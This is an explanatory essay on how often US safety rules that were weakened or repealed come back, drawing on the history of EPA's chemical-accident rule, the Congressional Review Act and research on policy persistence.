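# How often safety rules return after disasters, and what that implies for AI

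## What it means for a safety rule to return

A safety rule is a binding legal requirement meant to prevent harm, whether in a statute, an agency rule or an executive order. Governments often adopt such rules after disasters. They later repeal or weaken some of them, and some of those return. How often that happens matters to anyone who works on banks, railways or chemical plants. It also matters for artificial intelligence, where people who agree on little else tend to believe that early choices about rules will be hard to undo.

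The American rule on accidents at chemical plants has been tightened, loosened and tightened again, and the government has now proposed loosening it once more. In April 2013 a fertilizer depot exploded in West, Texas, killing 15 people, and that August President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve chemical safety. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued new duties in January 2017. It rescinded most of the new accident-prevention duties under President Trump in December 2019, then issued a similar, somewhat longer set under President Biden in March 2024. In February 2026, with Trump back in office, it proposed to rescind or modify much of that set, according to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The rollback was still only a proposal in late September 2026, when Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes it, updated its *Five Things to Know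 About Chemical Disaster Prevention*.

### Four stages, four rates

Before anyone can say that a safety rule came back and stayed, four things have to happen, and each has its own rate.

- Adoption: a disaster produces a rule. The rate is the share of disasters that do so.
- Weakening: a legislature, agency or court repeals the rule, strikes it down or cuts it back in substance, or lawmakers let it expire. The rate is a share of adopted rules.
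- Return: the weakened rule comes back in some form. The rate is a share of weakened rules.
- Survival: the returned rule is still in force a set number of years later. The rate is a share of returned rules.

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred, so it depends on which cases go in the denominator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 disasters lead to 40 rules, that governments weaken 20 of the 40, and that 8 of the 20 return. The return rate is 8 in 20, or 40 percent. As a share of all adopted rules, the figure is 20 percent, and as a share of disasters, it is 8 percent. People may call any of these three figures the base rate for safety rules coming back.

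The mix-up is harder to spot in ordinary argument because nobody states a denominator. A campaigner who believes that only disasters get rules passed is making a claim about adoption, while an industry lawyer who expects a new rule to be weakened after news coverage fades is making one about weakening. Both can be right, but neither claim is about how often rules return. The rates also need a time limit. A rule that an agency weakened in 2025 has had little chance to come back by 2026, so counting it as a failure will understate how often rules return.

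### What counts as a return

Reinstatement means a weakened rule comes back with substantially the same duties on substantially the same parties. Replacement means it comes back in another form, such as a narrower rule or one made by another level of government. If neither happens by the end of the period, the outcome is non-return.

The 2024 chemical rule looks like reinstatement with additions. EPA again required safer-technology studies, outside audits and root-cause investigations. It also required some plants to put safeguards in place and gave workers a way to report hazards anonymously. A telecoms case is a clearer replacement. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a broad set of privacy duties for telecoms companies, which Congress struck down the next year. In 2024 the commission adopted an order that covered only the reporting of data breaches. What counts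 as a return is partly a matter of judgment, and a count that includes any later rule on the same hazard will be much higher than one limited to reinstatements.

A rule can also return long before anyone has to comply with it. Most of the 2017 chemical provisions never went into effect, according to EPA's page on the 2024 rule, *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*. Several of the 2024 duties are due to start only in May 2027, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a note by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. If EPA finishes its rollback before then, it will have adopted and rescinded those duties twice without companies ever having to comply with them.

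Returns also differ in what causes them. Some follow a new disaster that serves as what political scientists call a "focusing event," a sudden, visible harm that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. Others follow a change of governing party. The chemical rule belongs mainly in the second group. EPA's administrator signed the rollback on November 20, 2019, and a week later explosions struck a chemical plant in Port Neches, Texas. The agency published the rollback in December anyway. EPA attributed the return to an order that Biden signed on his first day as president in January 2021. The cause matters for forecasting because elections, unlike disasters, come on a fixed calendar, and a return that depends on one party holding the White House is vulnerable at the next election. Many returns follow both an accident and an election, and the historian then has to judge which mattered more.

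### How American rules are made and undone

Congress makes a statute when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster. Repeal takes another statute, so it faces the same hurdles. Those hurdles protect a rule already in law, and they equally obstruct the return of one that Congress has removed. Congress can also weaken a rule more quietly by forbidding an agency to spend money on carrying it out.

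Most detailed safety duties are agency rules. Congress gives an agency power over a subject by statute, and the agency writes the details. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final rule, which takes effect at least 30 days later. An agency must generally follow the same procedure to repeal a rule as it used to issue it, a principle from a 2015 Supreme Court decision, according to *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), a guide from Harvard's environmental law program (EELP).

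An agency repealing a rule must also give reasons. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021), a legal overview for Congress, explains that courts examine a repeal as closely as the original rule. The agency has to show that the new policy fits the statute, that good reasons support it and that the agency believes it is better than the old one. If the new policy contradicts factual findings behind the old rule, the agency has to address them. It also has to consider people who relied on the old policy. Courts generally treat delaying a rule's start date as a change to the rule. In August 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out EPA's attempt, a year earlier, to delay the 2017 chemical duties.

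Some routes are faster. A new president usually freezes the last one's unfinished rules, and agencies can generally withdraw a rule without asking for comments if it has not yet appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. An agency can also skip comments for "good cause", which courts have read as an emergency exception. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026) argue in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* that agencies now use it well beyond emergencies. In July 2025, for example, EPA extended deadlines for oil and gas companies to limit methane emissions, with immediate effect and no prior comment. Environmental groups sued. EPA took comments afterwards and issued a final version in December. The court then dismissed the case against the July rule as moot without deciding whether skipping comments was lawful, and the companies had already had the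 extra time since July.

An executive order is the easiest instrument to make and to lose, because a president can sign or revoke one alone. Biden's order of January 20, 2021, led to the 2024 chemical rule, and Trump revoked the order exactly four years after it was signed. The rule survived because EPA had issued it under the Clean Air Act and has to undo it by rulemaking. The Trump administration has tested that requirement. In April 2025 the Department of Energy dropped a water-flow standard for showerheads without taking comments, a week after Trump ordered it to. Nobody sued, perhaps because nearly all showerheads already met the standard. But in December 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts rejected a halt to wind-energy permits that agencies had justified by citing the president's instruction. Hart-Curran and Kranz think the same reasoning applies to repeals.

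### Other ways a rule can end

When a court strikes down a safety rule, whether the rule can return depends on the court's reason. An agency that made a procedural mistake can redo the rulemaking, but if the court holds that the statute never gave the agency the power to issue the rule, only Congress can bring it back. The second kind of ruling has become a greater risk since 2024, when the Supreme Court decided in *Loper Bright* that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

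A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, so opponents don't need to pass a repeal. In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years, and the ban expired in September 2004.

Pre-emption, where a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules, prevents a common form of replacement. The Clean Air Act generally keeps states from setting their own vehicle emission standards, but California may do so if EPA grants it a waiver. In 2025 Congress cancelled three such waivers. California sued, and by February 2026 the court had not ruled.

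Congress cancelled the waivers under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which also restricts the return of cancelled rules. Agencies must send new rules to Congress. For 60 legislative days (days on which Congress formally sits, so the period can run for many months), the Senate can vote to disapprove a rule by simple majority, with no filibuster. If the House agrees and the president signs, the rule is void, and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a later statute specifically allows it.

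Presidents rarely sign repeals of their own agencies' rules, so the act matters mainly when the White House changes hands. If an agency submits a rule in the last 60 legislative days of a session, the next Congress gets a new 60-day window to overturn it. Congress used the act once in its first 20 years, then 16 times in 2017, three times in 2021 and 22 times in 2025. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* counts nine of the 22 as departures from normal practice. Under Biden, its co-author Richard Revesz ran the White House office that reviews agency rules, and the article is partisan in places. But it is undisputed that Congress cancelled the California waivers after its own auditors and the Senate's adviser on procedure had both said they were not rules.

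The exposed period at the end of Biden's term began on August 16, 2024. EPA had published the chemical rule that March, before the period began, so the Trump administration has had to use the slower process of a new rulemaking.

The act does not define "substantially the same", and its meaning was an open question for almost 30 years. A federal appeals court gave the first answer in August 2025, in a case about the FCC's data-breach order. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) describes how the judges disagreed. The majority compared the whole 2016 rule with the whole 2024 order and found them different, because breach reporting had been only a small part of the 2016 rule. It added that the breach provisions also differed, for instance because the 2024 order gave companies more freedom over how to notify customers. The dissenting judge compared the breach section of the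 2016 rule with the 2024 order, found only minor changes, and warned that agencies could now get around Congress with technical edits.

The majority reads the act as mostly blocking reinstatement and leaving replacement open. Under the dissent's reading, Congress could permanently bar every part of a broad rule by striking the rule down. The question is not settled. The companies asked the full court to rehear the case, the FCC obtained a pause while it reviewed its order, and the ruling may not stand if the commission changes its position.

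There is little evidence from before that case. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review Act Issues for the 117th Congress* lists two rules that agencies had reissued after disapproval, out of the 17 that Congress had struck down by the end of 2018. One concerned drug tests for people claiming unemployment benefits and the other came from the securities regulator, so neither is much evidence about safety rules. Both also came back under the president who had signed the disapproval, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a rival party tries to revive a rule.

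In the European Union, a regulation binds companies directly in every member state, while a directive sets a goal that each state writes into its own law. In most fields the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must both agree to it. Repeal follows the same process, so no one official can revoke an EU law with a signature, and a single national election seldom changes enough votes to reverse one. The institutions can still agree to trim or postpone a law before its duties begin.

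### Path dependence and the persistence effect

Path dependence is the degree to which an early choice changes what is in place much later. One way to put a number on it is the persistence effect: the chance that a policy is in force years later if lawmakers adopted it, minus the chance that it is in force if they rejected it. In symbols,

persistence effect = P(in force in year *t* | adopted) − P(in force in year *t* | rejected).

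Suppose, again with invented figures, that after 20 years 75 of every 100 adopted rules are in force, along with 45 of every 100 similar rules that lawmakers at first rejected. The persistence effect is 75 − 45 = 30 percentage points.

A rule's survival for decades doesn't prove that the original decision to adopt it mattered, because the rule might have become law later anyway. People often forget to check how many rejected rules eventually became law. If 75 of 100 adopted rules were still in force, and 75 of 100 rejected rules had also become law by then, the original decisions would have had no effect on the number of rules in force. A rule can also last a long time without being hard to undo. Lock-in is the extreme case of being hard to undo, in which an early choice cannot practically be reversed.

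The effect of a repeal can be calculated the same way, as the chance that a rule is in force years later if lawmakers kept it minus the chance if they repealed it. When repealed rules often return and stay, that difference is small, and the repeal mattered less than it first seemed. This is hard to measure because the rules lawmakers adopt tend to be more popular than the ones they reject, and might have lasted better for that reason alone. To avoid this problem, researchers have compared proposals that barely passed with proposals that barely failed, and found large effects.

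## Theories of why rules stay, fade or come back

Adopting a rule can make it much more likely to be in force long afterward, but governments weaken many rules within a few years. Scholars have theories to explain both outcomes, and they disagree about which is normal.

### Rules that dig in

The best-known account of why policies last is by the political scientist Paul Pierson. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), he borrows the idea of increasing returns from economics. Each step makes the next step in the same direction more attractive, so switching to an alternative gets harder over time. He reserves "path dependence" for processes of this kind, which is narrower than saying that history matters, since an early choice can also shape later events by provoking a backlash.

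He illustrates the idea with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats until the urn is full. Nobody can predict the final mix, but the early draws largely decide it. Drawing red first instead of black raises the expected final share of red from one third to two thirds. On the hundredth draw, drawing red instead of black raises it by about one percentage point.

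In markets, an early choice becomes hard to reverse when set-up costs are high, when people learn by using a product, when they benefit from choosing what others choose, and when they try to back the likely winner. Pierson argues that laws meet the same conditions. A company that has bought equipment and trained staff to comply with a rule has less to gain from repeal than it had on the day the rule passed. Politics adds other obstacles. Groups with authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their favor. Politicians who face voters soon have little reason to accept the disruption of switching now for benefits that will arrive when someone else is in office. Lawmakers who expect to lose power may deliberately make their policies hard to undo. Policy still changes, but the change is "bounded" until something disrupts whatever was holding the policy in place.

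A rule should therefore be easiest to remove before anyone has adapted to it. The chemical accident rule fits, because EPA rescinded most of its new prevention duties before companies had to comply with them. Weakening should become rarer as a rule ages. A repealed rule should become less likely to return over time, because once companies have built plants and habits without it, bringing it back costs more each year. If a rule does return, it should be fairly safe once it gets through its early years. A falling rate of repeal would not prove Pierson right, though, because the least popular rules may be repealed first, leaving those with more support.

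The economic historian Robert Higgs gives crises a larger role. In his Econlib encyclopedia entry on the growth of government, he writes that the world wars and the Great Depression each had a "ratchet effect". Much of the wartime expansion ended with the war, but some of it stayed. His book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) made the idea well known. In his account, government grows slowly in normal times, expands abruptly in a crisis, holds steady, retreats part of the way, and then grows again from a higher level. The ratchet is a claim about what would have happened without the crisis. If government ends up where slow growth would have taken it anyway, the crisis had only a passing effect.

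Higgs explains the expansion partly by hidden costs. In an emergency, people want action and cannot easily judge it, and officials prefer measures whose costs don't show up in taxes. Drafting soldiers looks cheaper than paying enough to attract volunteers, but the draftees bear the difference. Safety rules have a similar advantage, since companies and their customers pay for them. The retreat is incomplete partly because agencies and the groups they serve resist cuts, but Higgs thinks changes in belief matter more. People live under the larger government, notice that the worst warnings did not come true, and stop objecting.

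Crisis measures also give later lawmakers models to copy. In 1918 a wartime labor board backed workers' right to organize. Congress wrote nearly the same right into a recovery law in 1933, the Supreme Court struck that law down in 1935, and Congress enacted the right again that summer. On Higgs's account, crises produce many rules, governments weaken them only in part, and the rules they remove tend to return in the next crisis and last longer. Most of the evidence concerns totals. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, the introduction to a symposium on Higgs, covers rising state and local employment, public spending as a share of GDP, and the growing bulk of regulatory documents. All of these can rise while governments repeal many individual rules.

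### When the public looks away

The economist Anthony Downs thought that public interest in a problem rises and falls on a schedule that has little to do with the problem itself. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, divides the "issue-attention cycle" into five stages:

1. A bad condition exists, and experts may be alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is also confident of a quick solution.
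3. People learn what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the way things are.
4. Interest drains away as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem stays in the background, with occasional revivals.

The cycle mostly applies to problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are no longer exciting to watch. Chemical accidents seem to meet all three conditions.

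Downs thought that institutions created at the peak of public attention "almost always persist" after it fades, often with less money. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for President Johnson's War on Poverty, but Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981. Head Start, a preschool program that the office launched, outlasted both.

Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, studied the focusing events that can set off the second stage. In *After Disaster* (1997) he stressed that the public and officials learn about such an event at the same time. Officials and companies therefore get no head start in defining the problem, and groups that already wanted change get a hearing. Together, Downs's and Birkland's theories suggest that rules will be adopted soon after disasters, slowly neglected more often than repealed outright, and brought back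 after new disasters. Neither theory gives a special role to a change of governing party, so the chemical rule is hard for them to explain.

### Do crisis laws fade or stick?

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, also thinks attention fades, but he expects the rules to fade too. Banks are few and well organized, which gives them an advantage over investors and depositors, who are numerous and scattered and each have little at stake. A crash briefly reverses that advantage. *Legislating for the Future* (Gould and Van Loo, 2025) quotes Coffee's view that only a "catastrophic market collapse" lets lawmakers overcome the financial industry's resistance. The industry then wins back some of what it lost, first while agencies are writing the detailed rules and later in Congress. Coffee calls the result a "regulatory sine curve." He wrote in 2019 that nearly all movement since 2012 had been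 toward deregulation.

Coffee and Higgs both describe a surge followed by a retreat. In Higgs's ratchet, each low point is higher than the last, while Coffee's sine curve returns to roughly the same level. Coffee's theory therefore implies that rules often weaken, return after the next crash, and then weaken again.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has the opposite worry, that crisis laws last too long. She argues that lawmakers under pressure act before they know what went wrong, and adopt "off-the-rack" proposals that advocates had ready before the crisis. The resulting laws fit badly, and mistakes are hard to correct because a bill can die at so many points in the American system. She proposes that financial laws passed in a crisis should expire after a few years unless Congress reviews and re-enacts them. Coffee replied, in their dispute over the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010,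 that the laws would come up for renewal when the public had stopped paying attention. The industry would then only have to block a renewal, which is much easier than winning a repeal.

Much of this argument depends on whether crisis laws weaken on their own. If they do, automatic expiry speeds up the decline, but if they last, it may be the only practical way to remove the bad ones. Romano could be right even if some provisions fade, because lobbyists can be expected to remove whatever costs their clients most, while a badly designed provision that costs them little may last for decades. Congress let the federal assault weapons ban lapse and has not renewed it, which is the outcome Coffee feared, but one case is weak evidence.

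### Politicians who overshoot

Regulation can go through cycles without lobbying. In *Regulatory Cycles*, Almasi, Dagher and Prato (2022) build a model in which politicians amplify swings in public opinion because they want to look competent. A politician caps the share of bank assets that can go into risky investments. The best cap is *K*/*ζ*, where *K* is the banks' own capital as a share of their assets and *ζ* is the fraction of their value that risky investments would lose in a recession. This is the highest cap at which the banks' capital can absorb the losses. With capital at 10 percent of assets, the cap should be 50 percent if risky investments would lose a fifth of their value, and 20 percent if they would lose half.

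Competent politicians know the loss rate. Incompetent ones know only what the public believes, and voters have to guess which kind they have from the cap. In optimistic times an incompetent politician sets the loose cap of 50 percent. Suppose a competent one knows that the assets really are fairly safe. The right cap is again 50 percent, but choosing it would make the two look alike, so the competent politician goes further, perhaps to 60. The signal works because the incompetent politician, who cannot rule out heavy losses, finds it too dangerous to copy. The competent one loosens just far enough to make copying not worthwhile, which is where

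expected welfare loss, as the incompetent politician sees it = 1/(*λχ*).

Here *λ* is the weight politicians give to public welfare relative to holding office, and *χ* is polarization, the weight voters give to partisan loyalty relative to competence. After a crash, the same motive leads a competent politician who knows that losses would be heavy to tighten the cap too much. This does not happen when public opinion is badly wrong. When the public is wildly optimistic, for example, a politician who knows the danger can set the correct strict cap, because no incompetent rival would risk doing the same.

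Almasi and colleagues conclude that polarization makes the problem worse, because both kinds of politician are more likely to choose the same rule in a less polarized electorate. But under the formula, where competent politicians do send signals, higher polarization reduces the electoral gain and therefore the overshoot.

The model suggests that rules tighten after busts and loosen in booms, and that restored rules last until the next boom. But its politicians set a new cap each time without having to repeal an old rule or overcome a filibuster, so it cannot explain why some rules outlast several booms. Britain's Bubble Act, one of the paper's historical examples, fits the model only in part. Parliament passed the act, which restricted the formation of joint-stock companies, in June 1720, while South Sea Company shares were still rising and before the crash later that year. Parliament repealed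 it at the height of another boom, but not until 1825.

### Harms that have not happened yet

All these theories start with a crisis or an existing rule. Gould and Van Loo ask why Congress rarely acts before the harm occurs. Prevention imposes immediate costs on a few firms, which can organize against it. Its benefits come later and are spread widely, and nobody can prove which crisis a law prevented, so members of Congress get little credit for it. Party leaders avoid bills that divide their own side, and few members or staff know the technical subjects well. When Congress cannot agree to regulate, it often spends money instead, but in finance, spending mostly helps clean up after a crisis. Even Dodd-Frank, which followed a severe crisis and had an unusually large Democratic majority behind it, passed the Senate by 60 votes to 39, and one more defection would have stopped it.

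Laws erode after they pass when later Congresses roll them back, agencies fail to enforce them, or courts narrow them. They also erode through "policy drift", in which a law stays the same while the world changes around it. For example, as lending moved to firms outside the banking system, banking laws covered a smaller share of finance. Counting the laws still on the books misses this kind of erosion.

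The filibuster can't explain why rules erode, since it obstructs repeals too. Gould and Van Loo attribute the erosion to lobbying, and they point out that rollbacks of financial laws in 1999, 2012 and 2018 all had support from both parties. Peter Conti-Brown and Brian Feinstein are more hopeful about Congress and describe many experiments in financial lawmaking. Gould and Van Loo answer that many of those cases come from earlier eras, loosened rules or only involved spending.

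Contrary to Romano, they advise Congress to assume that its successors will do too little, and to pass laws that are stronger than would otherwise seem necessary. Congress could set minimum standards that agencies may raise but not lower, let states and private parties enforce the law, and include duties that start automatically when conditions change. For example, lawmakers who disagree about what AI will do to jobs might still agree on rules that would take effect if unemployment passed a set level. If the advice is sound, laws with these features should last longer than laws without them.

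### What each theory predicts

None of these writers used the four stages of adoption, weakening, return and survival, so several entries in the table are inferences from their arguments. The theories differ most on whether a rule becomes less likely to be weakened as it ages, and whether it needs a new disaster to return.

| Theory | Adoption | Weakening | Return | Survival of returned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
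| Pierson: increasing returns | Depends on timing | Most likely early, then rarer | Less likely with each year after repeal | Good after the first few years |
| Higgs: ratchet | Surges in crises | Common but partial | Likely in the next crisis, on the earlier model | Better each time |
| Downs and Birkland: attention and focusing events | Soon after disasters | Neglect more than repeal | After a new disaster | Long, with less money and attention |
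| Coffee: sine curve | Only after a crash | Common once attention fades | After the next crash | Until attention fades again |
| Romano: badly made crisis laws | Fast and poorly designed | Rare without expiry dates | Seldom needed; by re-enactment if laws expire | Long, even for bad rules |
| Almasi and colleagues: signaling | Too strict after busts | Too loose in booms | When public opinion turns against finance | Until the next boom |
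| Gould and Van Loo: future harms | Too rare, mostly after crises | Common, including by drift | Rare without a new crisis | Poor unless the law has built-in protections |

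## Studies of how long adopted policies last

Researchers have measured how long American policies last when they come from referendums, Congress and, less completely, executive orders. None set out to study safety rules, but their results bear on whether a rule becomes less likely to be undone as it ages, which the theories disagree about.

The largest study, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, follows more than 800 state policies that voters narrowly approved or rejected since 1900 (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, 2023). When he announced the study in 2023, he gave the example of Oregon, which had an income tax while neighboring Washington did not, seemingly because of choices made nearly a century earlier. He wanted to know whether such cases are typical.

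### Narrow wins and narrow losses

Approved policies are usually more popular than rejected ones, so Freitas-Groff compared only measures that had won or lost narrowly. Suppose one state approves a tax with 50.4 percent of the vote and another rejects a similar tax with 49.6 percent. Bad weather on polling day could have reversed either result, so voters in the two states probably have similar views on the tax. The states may differ in other ways, but those differences should roughly cancel out over hundreds of measures. If the approved policies are still far more common decades later, the most likely reason is the vote itself.

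Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. The researcher plots measures by their vote margin *m* (the share in favor minus the share needed to pass), fits one curve to the measures that failed and another to those that passed, and reads off the jump between the curves where the margin is zero:

effect after *t* years = lim *m*→0⁺ P(in force in year *t* | *m*) − lim *m*→0⁻ P(in force in year *t* | *m*).

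This is the persistence effect for borderline measures. The estimate is valid only if nothing else changes abruptly at the line and nobody can push a close result over it, since people with that much influence might also be good at protecting the policy afterward.

Freitas-Groff traced what happened to policies in a subset of states after referendums decided within 2.5 percentage points of the passing threshold. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 percent of the narrowly approved policies were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrowly rejected ones.

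Almost two in five rejected policies later became law, most of them in the first years or decades after losing. Immediately after a vote, the share of winning policies that are law is close to 100 percentage points higher than the share of losing ones. This gap shrinks as supporters of the rejected policies try again, then levels off. Freitas-Groff estimates the gap's half-life at about 50 years.

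People who estimate the value of a policy campaign often assume that winning is equivalent to about five extra years of the policy. Freitas-Groff thinks the average is probably at least 100 years, which goes beyond the data. Only policies that were on the ballot by the early 1920s can have a 100-year record, so the longest estimates depend on the oldest referendums, and the average depends on what happens after the records end. But even on a much more cautious reading, five years seems far too short.

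The 80 percent figure counts only whether a policy was in force on a given date, so it doesn't show how often policies were repealed and later restored. A policy that a state repealed in 1950 and restored in 1960 counts the same in 2020 as one it never repealed. About a fifth of the approved policies were out of force after a century, but the share that lawmakers repealed at some point may be higher.

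### Why narrow results last

Freitas-Groff argues that ballot outcomes last because people lose interest. A policy tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest then drifts back toward its normal level. Once few people care, nobody spends the money and effort needed to repeal an approved policy or revive a rejected one, so the original decision stands by default. According to a summary by Stanford's social science institute, IRiSS, one implication is that many policies are out of line with social welfare.

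He also looked for signs that voters change their minds after living with a policy, or that a policy creates its own supporters, and found no evidence of either. This fits poorly with Pierson's increasing returns and with Higgs's view that people get used to a larger government. He found weak signs that passing a policy sometimes leads to stronger versions of it or to a backlash, but these effects were small.

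The evidence that policies last because people lose interest in them is partly indirect, since it rests on which policies last and how well a model fits them. The most useful check compares prominent policies with obscure ones. If inattention protects policies, those that people keep caring about should be less secure. Persistence was modestly weaker for measures that had drawn more news coverage before the election season and for those that directly affected more people. It did not vary with a policy's topic, political leaning or importance, whether Freitas-Groff rated importance on a five-point scale or used official forecasts of the policy's effect on the budget. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger.

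Coffee also starts from fading attention, but expects rules to weaken because only the public stops watching. In Freitas-Groff's account, both sides move on, so the policy stays in place. Which account fits a safety rule better probably depends on who is still paying for the rule. Most people who voted against a ballot measure on, say, daylight saving time have little reason to hire lobbyists ten years later, but a chemical company that has to pay for outside audits is reminded of the rule each time it pays.

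Persistence was also weaker for policies that could be adjusted by degree. Failed tax proposals and failed bills in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, which is close to what replacement means for safety rules. Many safety rules are also adjustable, since they set an exposure limit, a capital ratio or an inspection interval, so they may behave more like taxes than like a yes-or-no question such as whether to allow casinos.

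Freitas-Groff extended the work to state laws, acts of Congress and referendums abroad, and found a similar pattern, although the samples were much smaller and ended earlier. He gives several reasons for caution. He has too few cases on any one subject to say whether an area such as pollution control behaves differently. He counts a policy as in force if some version of it is, but this could miss a looser substitute that passed. Close votes are also a special case. Policies with broad support are more likely to pass eventually even if they lose the first time, so losing should affect them less. In his simulation of this, the effect after 100 years was about 25 percent smaller for initiatives with more than 55 percent support, which would reduce 40 points to around 30.

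### Trying again after a defeat

The 40-point effect applies to a measure that already has organized backers, who may try again if they lose. The effect would be larger for a cause that nobody else would take up. Using a method that other economists developed for school bond votes, Freitas-Groff estimates that a successful campaign for such a cause raises the chance of having the policy later by about 60 points. The method assumes that winning has the same effect on a tenth attempt as on a first, which he calls a fairly strong assumption.

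*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) examines how often backers try again and how often they succeed. It covers 1,640 local referendums on buying or preserving open land, held in 1,031 American municipalities between 1988 and 2012. The study also uses regression discontinuity. Results did not bunch just above the passing line, which would have suggested manipulation.

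Within five years, municipalities that had narrowly lost a vote held 0.47 more referendums than those that had narrowly won, and passed 0.28 more. Gill and colleagues take this to mean that nearly half of the losers tried again and more than a quarter won a later vote. That reading is slightly imprecise because the figures are differences between two groups, and, as they acknowledge, part of the gap could come from winners holding fewer votes once they had their money. Second attempts succeeded about half the time.

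In places that had lost by less than 10 points, support rose by about 11 percentage points between the first vote and the second. Gill and colleagues could not tell whether voters had warmed to the idea or the first result had been low by chance. The places that tried again were also not a random sample, since organizers are more likely to return to the ballot when they expect to win. Across all municipalities, places that lost and tried again asked for roughly 40 percent less money per resident than places that won and returned to the ballot. That gap was smaller among close votes. On average, places that lost the first time never caught up in conservation funding.

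The finding that half of second attempts succeed doesn't contradict a persistence effect of 40 points, because it covers only the losers who tried again. If about half of the losers try again, and about half of those succeed, roughly a quarter of all the losers get what they wanted within five years. Freitas-Groff's comparable figure for state policies is just under 40 percent after a century. In both studies, supporters often reverse a defeat, mostly early, but most defeats stand. The match is only approximate, because a land bond pays for land once, which leaves little for a later government to repeal. The land records also don't show whether a second vote concerned the same property.

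A repealed safety rule is somewhat like a rejected referendum, because its supporters have lost and must decide whether to spend money on another attempt. If the analogy holds, most rules that return should do so within the first few years after repeal, and most of those that haven't returned by then will stay repealed.

### Repeals in Congress

The government keeps no list of the major laws Congress has repealed, so the political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead compiled one from old newspapers and historical reference books, as described in LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015). They found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, about 1.3 per two-year Congress. The list includes several New Deal laws repealed in the 1990s, tax laws from the 1920s, and the Chinese Exclusion Acts, repealed in the 1940s.

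Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, found that the largest influences on the likelihood of repeal were how firmly the majority party controlled the agenda and how far elections had shifted the "gridlock interval", the range of existing policies that no coalition can change because some group with blocking power prefers to keep them. Repeals were also more likely when a party won both chambers after a long time out of power. The standard example is the Republican takeover of Congress in 1995, after decades of mostly Democratic control. Within five years Congress had ended the national speed limit, the main federal cash welfare program and the Glass-Steagall separation of banks from securities firms.

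For a later book, Ragusa and Birkhead sorted every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years into five types. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber and less likely than the others to become law, even after allowing for other features of the bills. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa gives three reasons. Sponsors of a new law can change its terms and trade favors until they have a majority, but a repeal offers only a return to the situation before the law. People who benefit from a law organize to keep it. And the party that passed the law will defend it as part of its record, whether or not it works.

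The comparison between types of bill probably exaggerates how hard repeal is, because members introduce some repeal bills to make a point. Between 2013 and 2016 Congress held more than 50 votes on repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, while Obama was in office and could veto any repeal. Such bills lower the success rate but are weak evidence of what happens when a majority seriously wants to repeal a law.

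The argument is also harder to apply to safety rules. Ragusa's main examples are benefits such as Social Security, whose repeal would hurt an identifiable group a great deal and help everyone else a little. Repealing a safety rule usually does the reverse, greatly helping the companies that pay for it, which are organized, and hurting everyone else a little. So organized beneficiaries, the second of Ragusa's reasons, protect a chemical accident rule much less than a pension.

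Ragusa and Birkhead also found that a law is most likely to be repealed in its first ten years, and that the chance then falls steeply. That fits Pierson's theory but doesn't prove it. Older laws can still be repealed, as when Congress removed the main barriers of the 1933 Glass-Steagall Act in 1999. The ten-year window broadly matches when most changes happened in the referendum results, but the explanations differ. Ragusa attributes the pattern to the groups that form around a law, while Freitas-Groff looked for that effect and did not find it.

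### A forecast and what happened to it

In early 2025, when Republicans had just gained unified control of the White House and Congress, Ragusa applied these findings to two 2022 laws that President Trump had attacked. The CHIPS Act subsidizes semiconductor factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act includes large tax credits for clean energy. Ragusa thought both had a good chance of surviving the new Congress because companies stood to lose billions, Republicans disagreed among themselves, and much of the money went to Republican districts. Eighteen House Republicans had signed a letter asking their leader not to repeal the energy credits "prematurely."

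The forecast was right about the CHIPS Act. In July 2025 Trump signed a large tax and spending law that raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 percent to 35 percent. The same law seriously weakened the Inflation Reduction Act. It ended the credits for buying electric cars that September and for rooftop solar panels bought by homeowners at the end of the year, and it set early deadlines for new wind and solar projects. Credits for nuclear power and battery storage survived for longer, and so did Medicare's power to negotiate drug prices. Ragusa had forecast only that wholesale repeal would be difficult, and the act is still law. But in a count of repealed statutes, the act would appear intact despite these cuts.

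Republicans passed the 2025 law through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate change taxes and spending by simple majority. Most safety duties don't qualify because they are neither taxes nor spending, but the penalties that enforce them can. The law set the fines for carmakers that miss federal fuel-economy standards at zero and left the standards themselves in place. In 2017, after failing to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Congress had likewise kept the requirement to buy health insurance but set its penalty at zero.

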